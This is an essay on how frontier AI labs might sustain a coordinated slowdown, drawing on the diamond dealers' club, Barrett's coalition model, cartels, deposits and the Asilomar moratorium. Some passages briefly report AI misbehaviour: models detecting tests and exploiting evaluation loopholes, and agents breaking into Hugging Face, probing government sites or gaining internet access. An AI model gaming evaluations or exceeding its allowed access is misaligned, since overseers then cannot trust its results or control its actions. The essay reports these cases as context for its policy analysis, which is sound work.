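The harm from removing a precaution depends a great deal on the type of risk. If people can already get help with a biological weapon from one unprotected model, another lab's filters will stop only those who don't think of switching, so removing the filters may do relatively little extra harm. This isn't true of precautions against an AI agent escaping its developer's control, because each lab's models could cause that disaster independently, and a lab's precautions are just as useful when its rivals are careless. A clause that treats both risks alike is therefore too permissive about escaping agents.

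Labs may also disagree about whether a rival has fallen short of its commitments. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes it harder to compare two labs' safeguards from outside. A lab that wants to relax its own safeguards can treat weak evidence as a sign that its rival has fallen short. If a third lab sees only that this lab has relaxed, it may do the same.

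A reciprocal clause in a pacing agreement would probably deter cheating better, because the other labs could reduce a cheater's lead by speeding up. But speeding up adds risk for everyone, so the threat is less believable from the labs that worry most about a catastrophe, particularly if the breach is small. A rival that knows how worried they are might exceed the limit slightly and expect them to overlook it.

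So far, labs seem to be following each other in weakening commitments more than deterring each other from it. The AI Safety Index's reviewers judged that four leading labs have weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. The labs might have done so without any clauses about rivals, but the possibility that other labs would relax in response evidently didn't stop any of them.

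## Membership and expulsion

When labs respond to a breach by dropping their own safeguards, everyone becomes less safe. Expulsion avoids this because the other labs keep their promises and withdraw only the benefits of membership from the offending lab. But it hurts that lab only as much as those benefits were worth to it.

### How much membership has to be worth

Suppose membership gives a lab benefits worth v per quarter that outsiders can't get. A breach brings the lab a one-time gain of G, and the others need L quarters to discover it and expel the lab. With a discount factor of d, expulsion deters the breach if

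**v × d^L / (1 − d) ≥ G.**

The left side is the present value of all the benefits the lab would lose from the day of its expulsion. If d = 0.9, L = 2 and G = 10, it comes to 8.1v, so v must be at least about 1.23. Less favourable conditions raise the requirement considerably:

| Conditions | Benefit needed per quarter (v) |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 1.23 |
| Discovery and expulsion take six quarters | 1.88 |
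| The group readmits the lab after two years | 2.17 |
| 20% chance each quarter that the race is decided (d = 0.776) | 3.72 |

Only benefits exclusive to members count towards v. A safety guide that the group publishes for everyone adds nothing to v, however useful it is. If an expelled lab can buy a substitute elsewhere, it loses only the difference in price or quality.

The formula also assumes that a lab stops gaining from a breach once it is expelled. A lab that keeps training above an agreed limit may keep gaining every quarter, and the lost benefits would then have to outweigh those gains too.

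### The diamond dealers' club

The diamond market operated for decades largely independently of the state, according to *Commerce Without Law* (2017), a Credit Slips review of Barak Richman's book *Stateless Commerce*. The trade would seem to need reliable courts, because diamonds are easy to steal and hard to value, and dealers often buy them on credit.

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, explained how this worked at the New York Diamond Dealers Club, the largest American bourse, or trading club. The club had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. Members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States, and they could also trade at all the other bourses in a world federation of twenty. Dealers who didn't belong to a bourse could still buy stones, but at a disadvantage.

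The club displayed an applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object, and then kept the new member on probation for two years. A member who brought an out-of-town dealer onto the trading floor had to guarantee any debts the visitor ran up there.

Members could make a binding deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". The seller then often waited 30 or 60 days for payment. If the buyer didn't pay, a New York court could take up to three years to reach a judgment, and probably wouldn't compensate the seller for the deals he had missed in the meantime. A lawsuit would also expose business that dealers preferred to keep secret.

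Every member therefore agreed to take disputes with other members to the club's own arbitrators, who were fellow dealers. Anyone who went to court without the club's consent faced a fine or expulsion. Members filed about 150 complaints a year, but only 30 to 40 of these reached a judgment. When one dealer falsely accused another of stealing a stone, the arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

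The club officially kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly. If he hadn't complied within ten working days, it posted the decision and his photograph in the clubrooms and informed every bourse in the federation. The bourses had agreed to enforce each other's judgments. These notices were much like the record of unpaid judgments in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model, except that merchants could consult them without paying.

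#### What the club couldn't do

The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. Bernstein called expulsion "a classic end-game problem", because an expelled dealer may feel he has nothing left to lose and take the club to court. An expelled member could reapply after two years, but the club didn't routinely readmit people.

In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, who published a weekly list of diamond prices. The official reason was that he had insulted the trade's ethics in the press, but according to Bernstein the members really objected to the list. Rapaport hadn't broken any contracts or left any debts unpaid, and the club couldn't shut him out of the industry. He challenged the expulsion in court, settled, returned as a member and later became one of the arbitrators.

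The expulsion failed because other dealers learned nothing from it that they needed to know about trading with Rapaport. If rivals expelled a lab over an oversized training run, the expulsion might fail for the same reason. The lab's customers would have little reason to leave if its products worked as well as before.

The club also had help with the hardest cases. Dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction, partly to remove the temptation to cheat. A New York court could confirm an arbitrators' award, although the parties seldom needed this because the publicity would ruin the loser's reputation. If an Orthodox dealer refused to pay, the arbitrators sometimes took him to a rabbinical court, which could ban him from the Jewish community. Labs have no equivalent of the public auction for their largest training runs, where they would be most tempted to cheat.

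### Why the same rules stopped working

Richman (2017) reported in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. He attributed the system's long success largely to family and community. A dealer who expected to leave the business to his children had a reputation to protect even at the end of his career, and an Orthodox broker could lose his standing among his neighbours as well as his work.

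Bernstein had already noticed some of the changes that would weaken the system. From the late 1970s, laboratories issued standard grading certificates for polished stones, and anyone could look up what such stones should cost on Rapaport's list. People with little expertise could now enter the trade, and profit margins fell. Bourses also opened in Asia, and dealers increasingly traded with people they didn't know.

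Later changes continued this trend. The internet let dealers offer certified stones to distant buyers, which reduced their need for a trading floor. De Beers, which had controlled 80–85% of the world's rough diamonds and rewarded dealers who followed its rules, lost its dominance. Much of the industry moved to India, beyond the reach of New York's gossip and rabbinical courts.

These changes made membership less valuable and probably made cheating harder to discover, while a dealer could still gain as much by cheating over a parcel of stones. Suppose he could gain 10 by cheating, membership is worth 2 a quarter to him, and others find out within two quarters. With d = 0.9, he would lose 16.2, so he stays honest. If thinner margins cut the value of membership to 1.5, or a more scattered trade doubles the time to discovery to four quarters, he still stays honest. But if both happen, he would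 lose only 9.8, so cheating pays even though the club's rules haven't changed.

Merchants also had to believe the arbitrators were fair. The trade magazine JCK reported that Israel's diamond exchange had decided to have a retired judge hear disputes of $400,000 or more. The chairman of the Israel Diamond Institute hoped a neutral jurist would renew confidence in the system.

Reciprocal enforcement made doubts about fairness more serious, because each bourse had to act on other bourses' judgments. *Arbitration Justice in Absentia* (Even-Zohar, 2008) discusses a New York panel's $640,000 judgment against a member of the Israeli exchange who hadn't been present. The decline wasn't the same everywhere or necessarily permanent, though. A lawyer quoted by JCK thought the New York club had done a great job of restoring its tribunal's credibility.

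### Voting people out of a group

Family, religion and courts also influenced diamond traders, so the trade's history can't isolate the effect of expulsion. *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) isolates it in a laboratory experiment that put 16 people in a group for 15 rounds. In each round, everyone received some money and chose how much of it to put into a common fund. Contributions made the group richer, but each person earned more by keeping their own money and sharing in what others gave.

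In one experiment, group members saw how much each person had contributed and could then vote to expel people. Anyone a majority voted against spent the rest of the experiment in a second group, playing the same game with half as much money per round. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of the money people had available. Groups that couldn't vote contributed much less.

This experiment is strong evidence that a credible threat of expulsion can change behaviour without any court. But the experimenters made expulsion hurt by halving the income of anyone who left, and a group of labs would have to impose such a loss itself. The players could also see exactly how much each of them had contributed. Those they expelled could no longer harm them, whereas an expelled lab could still cause a disaster that affected all the others.

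### Why voluntary groups stay small

Threatening to expel a lab doesn't work if the lab would rather be outside. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, showed why this problem is common. He studied countries that share an environment, such as the atmosphere, and can join or leave an agreement to protect it. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

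In a simplified model with six labs, each unit of safety work benefits every lab by 1, and doing x units reduces a lab's own net benefit by x²/2. A lab on its own does one unit, because it counts only its own benefit. Labs in an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so each member of a group of four does four units. Without any agreement, each of the six labs has a net benefit of 5.5.

| Labs in the agreement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | What a member gains by leaving |
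|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 18 | None outside | 7.5 |

The six labs do best as a group if they all stay in the agreement, which gives each a payoff of 18. But a lab that left would get 25.5, because it would do very little safety work while the other five kept doing a lot. Labs therefore leave until only three remain. With three members, the six labs together achieve about a third of the possible improvement over having no agreement. If there were 60 labs in this example, the stable number would still be three, and they would achieve a far smaller share of the possible improvement.

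Barrett concluded that, in general, an agreement can attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. When a great deal is at stake, members have to make large sacrifices, and outsiders benefit without making any.

Two features of the AI race could change this result. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that labs facing a severe enough danger prefer to pace whenever their rivals do, leaving is less attractive than in Barrett's model. But a lab that leaves a pacing agreement escapes the burden of complying and may also overtake the members, which makes leaving more attractive.

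#### Making it expensive to stay out

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled the world as 15 regions and found that without penalties on outsiders, no stable agreement did much about climate change. He proposed a club whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In the model, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring most regions in at a carbon price of $25 a ton. Higher carbon prices were harder to sustain.

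The tariff is credible partly because it costs the members little, unlike punishments that hurt both sides. A small tariff is enough because most countries earn so much from trade that they would lose more from the tariff than they would save by polluting freely.

In the example with six labs, a penalty of 4 on every outsider would be just enough to keep five labs as members, and a penalty of 7.5 would keep all six. The larger penalty is substantial, at more than 40% of what a member earns. Frontier labs don't trade with one another as countries do and can't impose tariffs, so they would have to find something else to withhold that an outsider badly wants.

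### What the Frontier Model Forum offers

The labs' closest equivalent to a diamond bourse is their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't include xAI. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three main conditions for joining. A company must have a proven ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms everything that has been widely available for at least 12 months. The company must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose serious risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support safety research and have review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Finally, it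 must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

These criteria cover admission but include no procedure for expelling a member. The Forum doesn't seem to have expelled anyone. Four companies founded it, Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and all six were still members at the time of the testimony.

It would also be awkward for the Forum to start expelling companies for weakening their safety policies. The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised four of the Forum's six members for retreating from commitments to pause. The members also fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it.

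#### The information that members share

The main exclusive benefit is information. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of it, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
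- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum could take part in the information-sharing arrangement. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Meserole called the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement", so the members could perhaps suspend a lab from it without removing the lab from the Forum.

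Some of this information probably has commercial value. An article titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways to detect Chinese attempts at distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). A lab that missed such a warning could lose part of its lead to a competitor that cheaply copied its model.

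But an expelled lab would have other sources. Meserole noted that many labs have their own channels to the US government, and Frontier Model Forum (2026) pointed out that threat intelligence is more mature in cybersecurity than in AI. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It has published a system for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is and invited outside comments until 21 December 2026 (*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*).

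This openness is good for safety, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. But the Forum can't threaten to take away anything that outsiders can also get, so sharing more of its safety work with them reduces its power over its members.

#### Whether that is enough

Nobody has published an estimate of what membership is worth, but the expulsion condition gives a rough idea of how much it would have to be worth to deter a breach. With d = 0.9 and a lag of two quarters, deterring a breach worth $1 billion requires exclusive benefits of about $123 million per quarter. For a more patient lab, with d = 0.97, about $32 million per quarter would be enough.

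If the Forum's warnings cut a lab's annual risk of a $10 billion loss from model theft by one percentage point, they would be worth $25 million a quarter to that lab. Even this generous estimate falls short of both figures. A breach that gave a lab a decisive lead in AI would also be worth far more than $1 billion.

Expulsion could deter smaller breaches, such as withholding an incident report, provided the labs agreed in advance that it was the penalty.

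### Benefits that would matter more

If the labs jointly owned an insurer, membership could offer something more valuable than warnings, and an expelled lab would lose its insurance. This would currently matter little to a lab that was willing to go uninsured. Expulsion would become a serious threat if large customers refused to buy from uninsured labs, and those customers might then also have a reason to care about a lab's standing with its rivals.

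Labs want computing power far more than they want insurance. In March, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition to develop an open model. Its members, including Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines, would share expertise, data and computing power. A company removed from such a group could no longer take part in the project, but it could still use the finished model, as anyone could.

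*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an organisation that would pair labs to share computing power, data and research findings, and charge a fee for each deal. Labs that met this way might later deal privately to save the fee, so the organisation would expel any it caught. Suppose a lab makes one deal per quarter, worth 10 to it, and pays a fee of 1. With d = 0.9, dodging one fee saves 1 but risks future deals worth 81 after fees.

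That threat is easily strong enough to make labs pay a small fee. It could also deter much larger breaches, because the benefit is so valuable. But the benefit would consist of the things labs need to race. Kapelko accepts that such deals would bring powerful AI closer and leave less time for safety research, and wants to compensate by spending the fees on alignment research. If that research also made models more capable, the arrangement could do more harm than good.

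A safer version might reward members with computing power that they could use only for safety work. But labs would value it less, and somebody would have to check how they used it.

Hollywood's studios once used their control of cinemas to make producers follow a shared code. No voluntary group of labs has similar control over access to AI's customers, but a government could give a group that control. Thomas describes how American brokerage firms can't trade securities unless they belong to FINRA, a self-regulatory body, so a permanent bar ends a firm's business. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and they compete fiercely. If membership were compulsory for AI labs, none could stay out, which would solve Barrett's problem. An expelled lab would lose its whole business, which would solve the problem of small benefits. But the labs would then rely on the state's power, even if they wrote the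 rules themselves.

### After an expulsion

Losing one member matters more to a group of six labs than to a diamond club with 2,000 members and a waiting list. Suppose each lab gets a benefit of 0.3 per quarter from each of the other five, or 1.5 in total. With d = 0.9, a lag of two quarters and a possible gain of 10 from cheating, that benefit is enough to deter all six from cheating. If they expel one lab, the benefit to each of the others falls to 1.2, below the 1.23 needed for deterrence. A justified expulsion could therefore cause the whole agreement to collapse.

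Expelling a lab would deprive the remaining members of its contributions, so they would presumably hesitate to expel anyone, particularly the leading lab, which probably contributes the most. If a lab knows how much the others need it, the threat of expulsion is less likely to deter it from breaking the rules.

An expelled lab is harder to control. A diamond dealer expelled from the trade can do little more damage to it, but an expelled lab still has its chips, researchers and models. It has already received the group's worst penalty, so the group can't punish it further for a second breach. If the agreement had placed evaluators inside the lab, they might have to leave just when the other labs most needed to know what it was doing. Some labs might welcome expulsion as an excuse to race.

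The diamond club's preference for suspension therefore makes even more sense for labs. With d = 0.9, a lab suspended for four quarters keeps about two thirds of its membership's value because it expects to return, and it would lose that value if it committed another breach in the meantime. The other labs could also make its return depend on keeping its evaluators and giving them full access during the suspension.

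## Conditional promises, deposits and temporary halts

Labs can suspend or expel a member only once they have formed a group, and each may be afraid to go first because it could end up slowing down alone. A lab can reduce this risk by making its promise conditional on others joining, by asking every party for a deposit, or by starting with a step so small that a cheating rival could hardly hurt it.

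### Promises that wait for other labs

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Labs could formalize this offer in a document that takes effect only once enough of them have signed it. In the earlier game between two labs, each earns 1 per quarter if both race and 3 if both comply. A lab that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses, because both keep racing and still earn 1. If the rival signs too, both can earn 3.

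With more labs, a high threshold also discourages free riding. In the six-lab example based on Barrett's model, a lab earns 18 in a full agreement but 25.5 if it leaves while the other five continue. If the agreement takes effect only when all six have signed, a lab that stays out blocks it and earns 5.5, so it does better to sign. But the other five could earn 13.5 each by going ahead without the sixth, so a lab that expects them to lower the threshold might still refuse to sign.

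The condition protects a lab only until the agreement begins. Once everyone has signed, a lab that secretly breaches the agreement still gets 5 instead of 3, so the labs need some other way to deter breaches.

Anthropic's statement was much looser than such a document. It expressed an expectation rather than a promise, and the offer depended on verification systems that didn't yet exist. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but left such questions for later discussions. The labs would also need a common starting date, because none will slow down if each waits for another to go first.

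Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down". A signed conditional promise would be an easy way for Anthropic to answer him, since it would bind the company only if its rivals signed too. OpenAI took a different position in a report released a day before Anthropic's statement, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

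### Deposits

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that businesses can support a promise with the modern equivalent of a hostage, something valuable that a party loses if it breaks its word. The simplest hostage for a lab would be money. A deposit deters a breach if

**chance of getting caught × deposit > gain from the breach.**

The deposit therefore has to be much larger than the gain if the labs are bad at detecting breaches:

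| Gain from the breach | Deposit needed if 90% of breaches come to light | If 50% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $22 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion |

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. Even if it deposited the full amount and half of all breaches were discovered, the deposit would deter only breaches worth less than about $40 billion. A lab that thought a secret training run could win it the race might expect to gain more than that.

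False accusations raise the deposit needed to deter cheating. If an honest lab has a 10% chance of losing its deposit and a cheater has a 50% chance, cheating adds only 40 percentage points to the risk. For a breach that would gain the cheater $1 billion, the required deposit rises from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. An honest lab can then expect to lose $250 million, so some honest labs would refuse to join.

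Deposits have one big advantage over expulsion and retaliation, which take away future benefits and so lose their force when the race is nearly over. Someone else already holds the deposit, so a lab can lose it even if it never deals with the others again.

#### Who would hold the money

A bank could hold the deposits in escrow, with instructions to return them on a fixed date unless a named evaluator certified a breach. Neither the bank nor the evaluator could penalise a lab alone, but together they could, which would effectively make them a third-party enforcer. The main difference from a regulator is that the labs would have chosen them and agreed to the penalty in advance.

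The escrow would also rely on courts, though it needs no new law. A lab that lost $10 billion would probably sue to get it back, and the bank would follow the escrow instructions partly because a court could force it to.

The labs would have to decide who receives a lost deposit. If it went to the other labs, they would have a reason to make accusations. Sending it to a charity, as the diamond dealers' arbitrators did with one penalty, would avoid this.

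#### Assets held by rivals

Labs could hold each other's deposits instead of using a bank, but cash deposits wouldn't deter cheating. If two labs each hand over $10 billion, a cheater forfeits its own deposit but keeps its rival's, so it loses nothing. Williamson illustrated the problem with a king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He should offer the plainer one, because the other side is less likely to want to keep her. Similarly, a lab needs to hand over something that it values highly and its rival doesn't. That rules out most of what labs own, including chips, research notes and model weights.

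Owning shares in each other could deter labs from cheating even if nobody would ever detect it. Suppose each of two labs owns 40% of the other. With the earlier payoffs, a lab that cheats a compliant rival earns 5 while the rival earns 0. The cheater's outside shareholders get 60% of the 5, which is 3, and nothing from the lab's stake in the rival. They would also get 3 if both labs complied, so with slightly larger holdings, cheating would leave them worse off.

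Rivals that owned 40% of each other would be close to merging, and antitrust authorities would probably object. If cheating were worth more than 6, no stake below half would be enough to deter it. Managers who simply wanted to reach superintelligence first might not care what their shareholders lost.

### A matchmaker that funds safety research

Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that would charge labs for arranging deals between them and spend the fees on alignment research. To get labs started, it would offer them an immediate benefit. It wouldn't need a minimum number of members, because even one deal would pay for some research. Kapelko would set the fee to match the extra expected damage from speeding the labs up.

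The proposal addresses what Kapelko, following earlier work, calls the "Suicide Region", in which each lab deploys its AI early to get ahead of rivals even though the expected result is a loss. Safety research can eliminate this region, but only if it does so before the leading lab reaches it.

The plan fails if too much of the research also makes models more capable. Suppose it fails when that share reaches half. By Kapelko's formula, if a quarter of the money ends up advancing capabilities, the fund needs twice as much money as it would if none did. At 40%, it needs five times as much. At half, no amount is enough, so arranging more deals doesn't help. Under a stricter way of adding up safety progress over time, a very large number of deals backfires even if only a small share of the money advances capabilities.

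Kapelko would fund only projects that score low on a measure of their contribution to capabilities, but accepts that some leakage may be unavoidable. For example, there is no settled test of how much interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, helps safety rather than capability. If labs that don't trust each other want a slowdown, it seems a poor first step to risk speeding each other up in return for safety benefits that are hard to measure.

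### Small steps that each side can check

Suppose a lab would lose 12 units, or 1 a month, if it slowed down for a year while its rival raced. If both labs instead agree to slow down one month at a time, and each checks on the other before agreeing to the next month, a lab whose rival cheats loses only about 1 unit. The labs can then take larger steps as they gain confidence. At every step, the rest of the agreement has to be worth more to each lab than cheating on that step.

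The speed of checking limits how small the steps can be. A lab that needs three months to find out whether its rival slowed down risks three times as much as one that can find out in a month. Slow checks also lengthen the whole process, since six steps with a six-month check after each would take three years. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of software tasks that models can complete would double ten times in that period. Embedded evaluators would make checking much faster.

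### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists managed a voluntary halt in 1974 without deposits or inspectors. It grew out of worries about a single experiment. In June 1971, Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack worried that this might cause cancer in people, as he recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). Berg postponed the experiment.

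In April 1974, Berg met at MIT with a group of scientists that included James Watson and David Baltimore. They wrote an open letter, now known as the Berg letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history, they asked researchers to defer two types of experiment:

- putting resistance genes into species of bacteria that didn't already have that type of resistance
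- linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own.

The letter urged only caution about linking other animal DNA to plasmids, which it said should "not be undertaken lightly." Other research could continue. The letter also called for an international conference to assess the hazards, so the halt had a natural end.

#### Why nobody broke it

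Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this presumably means that no breach came to light. But a secret breach would have been nearly pointless, because scientists earn credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publishing would have revealed to the whole field who had broken the moratorium.

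Journals could then have refused the paper, colleagues could have shunned its authors, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, could have turned down their next grant. None of them had promised to do this, but a scientist considering a forbidden experiment still had to wonder whether they would.

It also helped that the people asking for restraint were giving something up. Berg had already postponed his own experiment. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered gene cloning and had more to gain from it than almost anyone, signed the letter too.

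#### How it ended

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers, physicians and journalists. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted the principles that researchers should plan containment as part of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The conference sorted experiments into classes with corresponding levels of containment, and research could resume on those terms.

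In 1976, the NIH issued guidelines based on this approach and made following them a condition of its grants, so the rules now had the backing of a funder with power over researchers. In Europe, a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization advised on recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1980, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

Compliance wasn't perfect, even with money at stake. In March 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco learned that they had inadvertently broken the guidelines while cloning the rat insulin gene. Some local governments didn't trust the scientists' arrangements. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium and lifted it only after a bitter debate.

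#### Why an AI slowdown is harder

The most important difference is that AI labs can benefit from work they keep secret. A biologist had to publish a forbidden experiment to benefit from it, but a lab can use a hidden model to speed up its research.

The labs also have far more money at stake than the biologists did. As Grace notes in a case study of Asilomar, recombinant DNA technology was only a few years old at the time. The commercial race had hardly started. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech until 1976. If Berg had written his letter in 1980, he might have had a much harder time persuading scientists to pause.

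Finally, the biologists knew what they were stopping and until when. Their letter and conference provided most of what Anthropic now thinks a credible pause needs, including people to decide when it should end. The AI labs would have to agree on a limit for general-purpose research whose dangers may take years to resolve.

### The labs' halts in 2026

By the end of November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had held back some of their own work:

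| Lab | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Paused some frontier training for two weeks | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that a coming model might be critically dangerous at hacking |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained internet access |
| Anthropic, November to January | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Higher standards of security and alignment, with no incident behind the decision |
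| Anthropic, from November | Will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | An experiment towards a speed limit |

OpenAI had its own reasons for both pauses. It explained the August decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. Before the September pause, OpenAI's agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later described the tighter controls under which work resumed.

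A careful company should stop if its models escape, but its rivals can't conclude from this that it would also stop because they had stopped. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting in September, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be difficult. No joint pause followed.

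#### How much Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic's delay is a better candidate for an opening move, because no incident forced it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects including alignment.

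The AI Futures Project thought the delay would do very little by itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. Pretraining is only one stage of building an AI system, and Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

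These two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic could lose part of its lead in six weeks while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. That might be acceptable for an opening move, since its main purpose is to persuade rivals to respond, but they have to believe that Anthropic made a real sacrifice. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could check more reliably whether the pause was real.

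#### Whether anyone followed

Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether any other company would also delay a model. By 5 December, only five days after Amodei's essay, no rival had announced a matching delay.

OpenAI answered the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted labs to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", so each company was in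 effect telling the other that it had already made a sacrifice by showing some restraint.

The one clear case of a lab matching a rival's offer was in September, when Altman promised outside evaluators the same access that Amodei had just offered. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down, so it makes sense that a rival copied this step first.

Amodei's "race to the top" may also work against a slowdown. He acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races to set an example, it induces others to copy its safety practices and also to race.

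#### A better opening move

Unilateral steps have so far done little to get other labs to reciprocate, partly because the labs taking them haven't designed them to. Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January whether or not OpenAI slows down, so OpenAI gains nothing by responding. If Anthropic had offered to extend its delay to twelve weeks on the condition that OpenAI and Google each delayed by six, both would have had a reason to respond.

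The 14-day wait is more promising, although many critics think it is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that its inadequacy nearly left him speechless. Lifland estimated that keeping to it throughout the takeoff (the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development) would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

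Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland expects this to delay the same milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their result doesn't independently confirm his.

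A waiting period suits small reciprocal steps because it is a simple number of days, it applies to every new frontier model, and an embedded evaluator can check when researchers start using the model. Anthropic could offer to wait 30 days once two rivals had kept to 14, and 60 days once they had kept to 30. If they refused, Anthropic would have risked only 14 days per model.

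## What ends such agreements: new entrants, outsiders and a last round

Small reciprocal steps could eventually add up to a real agreement between the labs, but the agreement would have to last. The largest body of evidence on how long such agreements survive comes from cartels, whose members have to enforce their agreements themselves because courts won't.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The average lifetime was between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample. Many cartels collapsed within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

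In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 5.8. The sample probably overstates how long cartels last slightly, because prosecutors are unlikely to pursue one that falls apart in a few weeks.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average lifetime |
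|---|---|---|
| Antitrust authorities, with no member volunteering | 49 | 7.8 years |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 years |
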